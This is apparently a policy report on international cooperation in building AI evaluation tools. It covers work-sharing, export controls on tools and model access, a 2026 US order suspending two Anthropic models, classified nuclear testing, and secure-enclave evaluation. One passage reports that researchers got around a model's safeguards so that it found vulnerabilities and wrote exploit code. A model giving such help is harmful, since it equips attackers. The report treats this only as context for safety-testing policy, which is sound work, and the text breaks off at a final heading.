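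The best protection against mismatched components is an early working version. Within the first month or two, the partners could connect very simple versions of all three components and run ten tasks from start to finish. They would find most mismatches while they were still easy to fix. One team should also have the authority to reject a component that doesn't fit, whichever government paid for it.

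Another weakness of splitting the work by component is that each partner understands only its own part. If the institute that wrote the sandbox leaves, the others may have the code but nobody who can safely change it. At least one engineer from another country should therefore work on each component. This adds some cost but makes a withdrawal less damaging.

Splitting the work by risk area gives each partner a whole subject. Britain might write the cyber tests, for example, and Canada the biology tests. Partners need little coordination because the tests can run separately, and specialists in one country can work together. This split also suits sensitive subjects, since fewer people have to see the most dangerous material.

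Dividing the work fails if partners come to rely on tests they can no longer judge. A government that leaves biology tests to its partner will gradually lose the staff who could tell whether a reassuring result was right. Its partner might also change priorities or decide that the results are too secret to share. Hartley's *The Economics of Smart Defense* describes a similar difficulty with plans for NATO members to specialise in different military roles. Specialising would save money, but each country would have to trust its partners to turn up in a conflict, since no court could compel them to.

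Some dangers would also involve more than one subject. An AI agent might break into a laboratory's ordering system to obtain materials for a pathogen, which is partly a cyber task and partly a biology task, and each institute could reasonably leave it to the other. The partners would need a joint list of such cases and a small group to write tests for them. Each government should also keep a few experts in every area who can question a partner's results, even if they could not have produced those results themselves.

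The most natural way to divide work on the multilingual refusal test is by language. Korean staff can write the Korean questions and Kenyan staff the Kiswahili ones, which avoids disputes over which country is better qualified. Governments can also add a language without redesigning the rest of the test.

Scores are hard to compare when each country's team writes its own questions. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Korean. The model may be less safe in Korean, or the Korean team may have written more subtle requests. To find out, the teams need to supplement their country-specific questions with a common set that bilingual staff have translated and checked in both directions.

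Dividing the work by language can also leave no one responsible for important languages, such as Hindi and Telugu, if no partner speaks them. And if each partner writes only the questions in its own language, one or two institutes will probably still control the scoring software. Each partner should therefore be able to reject the scoring software for its own language.

For the refusal test, it seems best to divide the work by language and have a small joint team handle the scorer. A cyber range suits a mixed arrangement, in which the host institute builds and secures the network and partners write separate attack scenarios in an agreed format. The host would be responsible for making the parts work together, and each partner would own scenarios it could reuse at home.

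Governments building software together would do better to list each partner's tasks from the start than to divide the work in proportion to what each pays. Proportional splits have proved awkward in defence projects when circumstances changed. On the FS-X fighter project, movements between the yen and the dollar altered the American share of the work even though the plan had not changed. For the production phase, the partners fixed an exchange rate and listed which items American companies would make. Software partners would also do better to let the lead engineer move a small task to whoever is free.

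### Transferring what people know

A partner needs more than a complete copy of the source code to use a tool well. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from Canada. He found that none succeeded using published instructions alone. The scientists who got it to work had been in contact with someone who had already built one and knew details the papers left out.

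Evaluators have knowledge of this sort too. For example, an experienced tester may recognise from a transcript that an agent failed because its debugger crashed, while a newcomer records that the model lacked the ability. Some of this can go into a manual, but a newcomer will learn it faster by reading transcripts beside the tester.

Secondments are a fairly cheap way to arrange that. The National Audit Office described exchanges of defence scientists as quick and relatively inexpensive to set up, and said their main benefit was technology transfer. In 1998 foreign scientists spent a total of 117 months on attachment in Britain, and British scientists spent 106 months abroad. The benefits were hard to measure and tended to appear over the longer term, so an AI institute should not expect much from a two-week visit. Six months would probably allow an engineer to build a substantial part of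 a tool, see it used in a real test and help correct it.

Both governments also need to send people who will come back to relevant jobs. If Canada sends an engineer to London for six months and then moves her to another department, the UK gains six months of work but Canada gains very little. Small institutes may struggle to spare anyone for that long, but they could start with a weekly session in which staff from both countries work on the same code and take turns leading.

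The partners can check whether the transfer has worked by giving the receiving institute a practical exercise. Without help from the original developers, its staff would install the tool from the source code, add a new task, change a scoring rule and find a fault that the developers had planted. Any step they can't complete shows where they need more training or better documentation. The partners should run this exercise before the visiting engineers go home, so that the staff can still ask them questions.

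## Clearing export controls and securing access to models

Sending source code, test results or a visiting engineer to a partner can count as an export, even between governments and without a sale. Export laws are mainly meant to keep weapons and related technology from hostile states, but they also cover some software and knowledge with civilian uses. Partners may therefore need a licence, a government's permission for a particular transfer. Most evaluation tools probably don't need one. Access to the models they test is less certain. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing two American models.

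### Whether sharing a tool is a controlled export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export control system for dual-use items, under the Export Administration Regulations. Partners first check whether the regulations apply to the tool. If they do, whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

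The regulations generally don't apply to published software and information, meaning material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. This exclusion covers Inspect's public code but not a private version that two institutes are still developing. Unpublished work may also be excluded if it comes from fundamental research and the researchers are free to publish it. But if the terms of a joint project give partners 30 days to remove hazardous details before publication, for example, the work may lose the research exclusion until the review is over.

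If the regulations apply, the partners check whether the tool is on a control list. Most harnesses probably aren't, and unlisted software can go to most countries without a licence. But a cyber range might contain listed attack tools, and a biology question set might include controlled information about producing a pathogen.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination country. In April 2024 BIS removed most of the licence requirements for dual-use exports to Australia and the UK, giving them nearly the same treatment Canada has long had. The same tool could still need a licence for Kenya. For both listed and unlisted items, the partners also have to check whether the recipient is on a US restricted list, and whether it will use the tool for something the rules prohibit without a licence, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

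US export rules can also apply to American code after it leaves the country. If controlled American software makes up more than 25% of the value of a British tool, Britain may need a US licence to pass the tool to a third country. The threshold is 10% for a few heavily restricted destinations. Partners can limit this problem by keeping controlled code in separate modules that they can remove before sharing the rest.

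A transfer inside the United States can also need a licence. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who isn't a US permanent resident counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in Maryland, for example, counts as an export to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, which computers run.

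### European, British and shared rules

In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 requires an authorisation to send listed dual-use items outside the bloc. This includes emailing software or making it available online to someone outside the bloc. Transfers between member states are mostly free. When the regulation took effect in September 2021, it included a general authorisation for sending most listed items to Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the United States, among others. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea were not on that list, so the EU could share a controlled tool more easily with some members of the Network than with others.

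Unlisted items can also need EU authorisation if they are meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The regulation has a similar rule for surveillance technology that might help a government repress its people. Neither rule is likely to apply to an ordinary AI test, though a tool that collects people's private messages to test an agent might need closer review.

Britain kept much of the EU's earlier system when it left the bloc, and its Export Control Order 2008 adds further rules. Britain also counts electronic transfers as exports, but its open general licences let exporters send many items to close allies without applying for a licence each time. Both systems largely exempt public-domain software and basic scientific research.

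Neither has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. A British institute can usually show controlled code to an American colleague in London without a licence, but would need to check whether it needs one before she takes the code home. The US institute would have to check before even showing similar code to a British visitor. Partners who exchange staff may therefore face different paperwork in each direction.

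Many export control lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on controls for weapons and dual-use technology, then put them into their own laws. In 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or make a program run an outsider's instructions. The controls cover systems for creating, delivering or commanding such software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

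Security researchers feared that they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. After its proposed version of the controls drew strong criticism in 2015, the US government renegotiated with its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 they agreed exceptions for technology shared as part of vulnerability disclosure or the response to a cyber incident. US rules with these exceptions took effect in March 2022, along with a separate exception that allows many other cybersecurity exports to friendly countries.

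The 2017 exceptions would cover only part of an evaluation. If a model finds a new flaw in widely used software, the testers can report it to the people responsible for fixing it. The exceptions would not cover sending a partner a program that directs a model's attacks, because the partner would use it to measure the model rather than fix a flaw, and because the exceptions apply to technology, not software. A harness that generates and delivers attacks could arguably fall under the intrusion-software controls, so its developers should get legal advice before adding that function to a shared private version.

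### The AUKUS exemption

Since September 2024, approved organisations in Australia, the UK and the United States have been able to exchange many military items without individual US licences. The exemption is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules for arms exports. Both sides of a transfer must qualify as authorised users, and the item must stay within the three countries. The US government also lists technologies that still need permission. Britain and Australia introduced matching measures.

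The AUKUS exemption could help if the three governments built a cyber range specifically for military systems. It would do little for an ordinary evaluation tool, which falls under the dual-use rules. Canada, also a natural partner for a cyber range, is outside the AUKUS exemption but has older exemptions of its own. A tool designed to use AUKUS rules might therefore be hard to share with the rest of the Network later. If civilian institutes want more partners, they should keep military components out of the shared version.

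### What happened to the controls on model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's design and enough computing power, can run the model without its developer. In January 2025 BIS added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the weights. It covered those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule made exceptions for many allies, but not for Kenya or Singapore.

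The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule was unenforced but still legally in effect in May 2026, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the list entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

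The US control list now has no specific entry for the weights of advanced models, but controls on users and uses still apply, and BIS can require a company to get a licence for a particular model. Partners should also check the tool and the weights separately, because permission to share a harness doesn't include permission to share a model that it tests.

The November rule could affect the computers partners use for testing. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore, with an exception for some US-related parties. A testing centre in Singapore might need a licence for its hardware even if it needed none for its software.

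Renting computing time may be simpler. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent no hardware, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. But the rule's restrictions on remote access target companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, not allied institutes.

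### How the US government withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

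Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

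US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards. Their method made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

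Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding, and said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

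The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide the next day. Mythos remained harder to get, because Anthropic had reopened it to a set of US organisations but was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

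Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said US CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. In his final letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments.

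### The legal instrument

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and manufacturing equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

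Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The second ground is an awkward basis for an order that also covered British and Canadian civilians.

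The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors did not think BIS already had it.

Harvard Law Review makes a related argument from the rules on object code. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though someone who has it can sometimes reconstruct the source code. It would therefore be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly, since the user never receives the model.

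The government could reply that access might eventually transfer some of a model's abilities, because users can train another model on large numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. It could also reply that a single answer might contain controlled technical information, but that argument would support restricting particular answers, and the letter applied to the whole model.

Under the existing regulations, the case against treating access to a model as an export looks stronger than the case for it, but the law remains unsettled. A US customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Partners still have to plan for similar orders, because a company facing possible criminal penalties will probably comply with an order before challenging it.

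BIS can also act quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that this kind of letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application normally receives (S&P Global, 2026). An agreement between US CAISI and a foreign institute would therefore not guarantee that either received warning of such a letter.

### The dispute over British testing

UK AISI lost access to an Anthropic model again in September, this time without any published export order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing.

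On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

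A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted a first look at the models so it could protect American systems before partners received them, and that it considered this reasonable because the developers were American. The official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Both accounts could be true if the US government had tested Astra first and then allowed the British tests.

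The British government played down the problem, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. De Zoete pointed out that Anthropic had not singled out his institute, because no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The lack of access still made it harder for people in Britain to find out what the model could do.

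On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day, he confirmed that UK AISI would be able to test new models before their release, and said it was already testing some, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The announcement did not specify all the models, so it is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Neither The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) nor NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a written guarantee, so access still appears to depend on the companies' voluntary agreements and on American policy, either of which could change again.

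### Securing something to test

Owning a cyber test, whether jointly or outright, would not have enabled Britain to run it on Mythos 5.1 in September. US CAISI could not have solved the problem by signing a better software contract either, because it does not own the models and cannot overrule the White House.

The separate agreement on access should cover the order and timing of tests. The US executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the American government access up to 30 days before a release. If a partner has to wait for the US review to finish, a 20-day review would leave it at most 10 days for its own tests. The two governments could agree to test at the same time, or set a deadline for the partner to receive the model.

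Governments should also decide what to do if one of them cannot get access to a model. The simplest fallback is for the country with access to run the shared test and send its partner the results. The partner still gets some information this way, but it has to trust a test it could not run itself. A written procedure agreed in advance would make the results easier to trust.

Open-weight models give institutes more independence and are useful for developing a shared tool and checking that it works. But testing them can't show whether a new closed model is dangerous, and an institute that tests only open models might miss the most important new abilities.

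The law firm Spencer Fane advises companies that depend on AI to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts, including what the supplier must do about a replacement. Partners building a test could likewise name two backup models and agree to keep paying the engineers during a suspension. Otherwise, a dispute over one developer's model could halt work on the test.

### A seconded official and a restricted model

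Suppose a British official joins US CAISI for six months. She is not a US permanent resident, and the British government still employs her. Britain and the United States have each written half of a test in which a model tries to break into an invented network. She runs the test on an American model subject to a letter like that of 12 June, then sends the results to London. None of the material is classified.

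| Step | May it need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| London sends its half of the test to the United States | Yes, from Britain | The code may include listed attack tools, though a general licence may cover them |
| The official reads the American half | Yes, from the United States | Showing her controlled source code is a deemed export to Britain |
| She runs the test on the restricted model | Yes, from the United States | The letter bars foreign nationals from using the model without a licence |
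| She reads the full record of the model's actions | Yes, from the United States | The record may contain controlled technical information |
| She sends the scores to London | Probably not | A score reveals little about how to carry out an attack |
| She sends the full record to London, or takes it home | Yes, from the United States | This is an ordinary export if the record contains controlled information |
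| London gives the test or full record to Singapore | Yes, from either country | British export law applies, and US rules may follow the American material |

The first two steps are probably manageable. If the partners have published the harness, they need to check only the private parts, such as the attack scenarios. Since the 2024 changes, Britain has also needed fewer licences for controlled American dual-use code than many other countries.

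The main obstacle is running the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption of 26 June covered listed organisations and their "foreign national employees". Even if US CAISI were on the list, a visitor paid by the British government might not count as a CAISI employee. The AUKUS exemption would not settle the matter, because it covers military exports and the letter relied on dual-use rules.

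Having an American colleague log in might not solve the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may also have to control indirect access, such as through an internal tool that sends a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model. A shared harness works the same way. If the official can type an instruction into it and receive the model's answer, she may count as using the model, even if it runs on someone else's account.

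A safer arrangement would have American staff control the entire run. The official could help write the test beforehand, then receive a summary that the Americans had checked for controlled information. She might learn that the model completed 12 of 40 attacks and usually failed when it needed a password, but she would not see the commands it used in the successful attacks.

That would satisfy the immediate need for a result but undermine the secondment, because she would miss the chance to study full records with experienced testers. Before she arrives, the two institutes should therefore ask BIS for a licence that names her, the model and the material she may send home. If BIS refuses, she could spend the six months working on an open-weight model and leave the restricted one to her American colleagues.

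## Sharing tools whose contents are secret

Two governments may be unable to show each other a test even if they hold every export licence they need. The questions may contain state secrets, the developer may refuse to reveal its model, or the test may lose its value once someone trains a model on it. Legal mechanisms allow governments to share some of this material, and technical methods allow them to run a test without sharing it.

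### Three kinds of secret

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, evaluators need questions from people who know the answers, and governments classify many of those answers. A cyber test might include a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about. The agency that classified the information normally decides who may receive it. A leak cannot be undone, and it could teach someone to make a weapon or reveal what the agency knows.

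Developers' confidential information includes model weights, training methods and unreleased products. Only the company can authorise the release of this information, and it might share little with an institute. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. But developers often give US CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If such a model's weights leaked, competitors would get the company's main product and criminals would get a version that rarely refuses harmful requests. Other developers might then stop offering their models for testing, which most do voluntarily.

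Test answers belong to whoever wrote the test. They may be harmless in themselves, but they spoil the test if they get into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models, and a finding that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. These leaks are often accidental, and an institute that doesn't notice one may go on reporting scores that are too high. Writing new questions costs money but restores the test.

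Testing an unreleased model for nuclear risks can involve secrets held by the government agency, the company that built the model and the institute that wrote the questions. The partners would then need permission from all three.

### The legal route for classified tests

Governments usually exchange classified material under a general security agreement. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets to an equivalent standard, use them only for the agreed purpose and report any loss. The agreement sets the conditions for sharing but doesn't oblige either side to share anything. A memorandum between AI institutes can't replace a general security agreement.

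Everyone who reads the material also needs a security clearance and a reason to see it. This is a problem for AI institutes, which recruit from companies and universities, often from abroad. A partner may therefore have the right agreement but no engineer who is allowed to read the material. Japan, for example, signed a general security agreement with the United States in 2007 but didn't begin clearing private-sector workers to handle sensitive economic security information until 2025.

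Originator control lets the government that supplied a secret decide whether the recipient may pass it on. Suppose the United States writes 60 questions for a classified cyber test, Britain writes 40, and both give them to Canada. If Canada wants to run the test with Japan, it needs consent from both governments. If only Britain agrees, Canada can share 40 questions, and Japan's score on those won't be comparable with Canada's score on all 100. The partners can reduce this problem by keeping a separate score for each country's questions from the start.

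Governments should also agree in advance which results they will treat as unclassified. A report that closely describes the questions will usually carry the same restrictions as the questions. Even a score alone can be sensitive if it reveals which abilities a government considers dangerous.

Members of Five Eyes already have secure channels and staff with security clearances. But the Cabinet Office says Britain and Canada plan to use these channels for "sensitive reporting", which suggests findings and warnings more than test software. To run a shared test on a classified network, each government would also have to approve the software for that network.

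### How this divides the Network

The Network's four Five Eyes members could exchange a classified test through Five Eyes channels, but the other six couldn't. The United States has separate security agreements with some of the six, including Japan and the EU, and could share a particular test with them one at a time. A member with no suitable agreement, or no cleared staff, would get an unclassified summary at most. A meeting of all ten could cover only material that every member may see.

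Access to nuclear secrets differs even within the group. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain and the United States exchange information about the design of nuclear weapons. The United States shares less of this information with its other allies, so Britain and the United States would probably be the only members with full access to a joint test of what AI systems know about nuclear weapons.

Political disputes can also change who is in which tier. In August 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. It suspended the decision that November, just before the pact would have expired. The exit terms for a shared tool should therefore also cover the end of such a pact.

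The most prominent classified AI test belongs to the United States alone. The June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to need a closer review. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for sharing them with allies. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency wants access to every model.

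Members with better access can help the others by publishing what they find. CEPA, a think tank, reports that when Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only organisation outside the United States allowed to assess its safety. Within a week, UK AISI published a warning that the model could break into previously secure infrastructure. Other governments could act on that warning without seeing the test, but they had to trust Britain's findings.

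### The US nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

The best-documented classified AI test involved one government and one company. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios first reported the work that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed the test was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

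After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read, so the company could build the classifier without seeing the more sensitive knowledge behind the list.

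Checking the classifier was harder, because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, more than 300 prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

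Anthropic reports that in this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, so if there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of them in the long run. This matters because nearly all conversations in ordinary use are harmless. Anthropic did find false alarms after deploying the classifier, when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified these as harmless.

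Anthropic published the method, the accuracy figures and some of the classifier's mistakes, but not the list of warning signs or the results of the NNSA's tests of Claude itself. Outsiders can therefore judge roughly how well the classifier works, but not how dangerous Claude was without it.

Two governments could copy the most useful part of this arrangement. The country with the secrets would write a weaker version of the test that its partner may see, then have its own experts check that it still gives the right answers. This takes time from people with rare skills, but it avoids having to get security clearances for the partner's whole team.

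### Ways to run a test without revealing it

Technical methods can reduce how much a government has to reveal when it shares a tool, but they can't make an unwilling government share. In the table below, the institute wrote the questions and the developer owns a closed model.

| Method | Who can read the questions | Where the model runs | Whom the parties must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
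| Open harness, closed test set | Institute and usually developer | Developer's computers | Developer not to keep or train on the questions | Writing new questions after a leak |
| Model goes to the test | Institute | Institute's secure computers | Institute to protect the model | Secure facility and staff |
| Test goes to the model | Institute and developer | Developer's computers | Developer to run the test honestly and not train on it | Low, apart from checking the results |
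| Secure enclave | Institute | Sealed part of a computer | Chip makers and whoever verifies the enclave | Legal work and code review |
| Cryptographic proof | Institute and developer | Developer's computers | The mathematics and the software that applies it | Very large amounts of computing |

With an open harness and a closed test set, partners share the software but keep their own questions secret. Britain and Singapore, for example, could both use Inspect and exchange only scores. Each could read the scoring code but couldn't tell whether the other's questions were any good. They should at least exchange safe examples in the same format, so that each can see what a correct answer looks like.

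This keeps the questions secret from the partner but not from the developer. When an institute tests a closed model over the internet, the questions reach the developer's computers in readable form. Developers can promise by contract not to record them, but Trask and colleagues warn that some could still end up in training data by accident. If the model is open-weight, the institute can avoid this by running the test on its own computers.

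Sending a closed model to the test protects the questions better. The NNSA and Anthropic worked this way, and agreements that US CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments. These environments are expensive and specialised. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud computing system authorised across the agency to handle secret nuclear weapons data.

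Developers rarely risk releasing their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading closed model's weights just to keep a test secret. A developer would probably be even more reluctant to send its weights to two governments, so one government would have to host the test. The other could send cleared staff or accept the host's results.

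Sending the test to the developer is cheaper, because the developer runs the questions on its own computers and reports the score. But the developer sees the whole test and could make a mistake or leave out a bad result. This method suits tests whose questions can safely be shown to the developer. The institute could rerun some of the questions to check the score.

### Secure enclaves

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that usually either the evaluator has to hand over its questions or the developer has to hand over its weights. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer, is meant to avoid that choice. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. Before the parties send anything,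 they compare this with the fingerprint they expect, a check called attestation.

The developer then uploads its encrypted model and the code that runs it, and the institute uploads its encrypted questions and scoring code. Both approve the code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. If either party wants to hide part of its code, the system can restrict the hidden part to a list of approved operations that can't send data out. The other party then knows the code can't leak its material, even without reading every line.

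UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small rehearsal without secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's questions. The process took about 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took just over one minute, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation this way, but it did not show whether either would trust the method with real secrets.

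In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, went first, using prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to Isaac and colleagues, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them, so human judgement was still possible.

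Trask and colleagues published no scores from these tests, but they describe the weaknesses. Google's model relied on some of the company's private code, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't confirm the operating system's fingerprint, because they couldn't rebuild the system exactly. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation, so the tests required a lot of trust in the company being tested. Two governments could improve on the pilot by using a cloud provider with no stake in the model and running the verification themselves.

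They would still have to trust the chips' makers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by working out secrets from a chip's timing or power use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave would reveal them. A government is therefore unlikely to put its most dangerous nuclear questions into any enclave outside its own secure buildings.

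Schnabl and colleagues also show how much the cost depends on the hardware. They ran three benchmarks on a small open-weight model, using enclaves that worked only with ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip of the kind developers normally use. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and the reports on both OpenMined pilots cite a slowdown of less than 5% for them, a figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

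The Cambridge design would also let an auditor check a developer's claim that the model on sale is the model it tested, without either side revealing its secrets. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the score to the exact model and test. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the system can confirm that it is the same model.

Size is the main technical limit. The Gemini pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them might reveal how a model works. An enclave is also better suited to question-and-answer tests than to cyber ranges, where an agent has to act on a large network of other machines.

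Enclave software is still a promising tool for governments to build jointly, because several institutes need it and its code should be public anyway. Britain and Singapore have each tried OpenMined's software, and in March 2026 US CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing with confidential data, models or benchmarks, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The three governments have dealt with OpenMined separately, but they could jointly pay for an independent security review and a standard set of approval forms. This would address the delays, which proved harder to remove than the computing cost in both pilots.

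### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false claim would almost certainly fail the check.

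The developer still has to read the questions to run them, so the proof protects the model but not the test. The proof also can't show that the test was good, or that the company sells the model whose fingerprint it published. Another technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer process encrypted questions without decrypting them, but it is also very slow for large models.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the proof systems as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclaves, which were already slow. No institute appears to have piloted one with a developer on a leading model. For now, proofs are better suited to verifying small calculations, such as the sum of a developer's scores.

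### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

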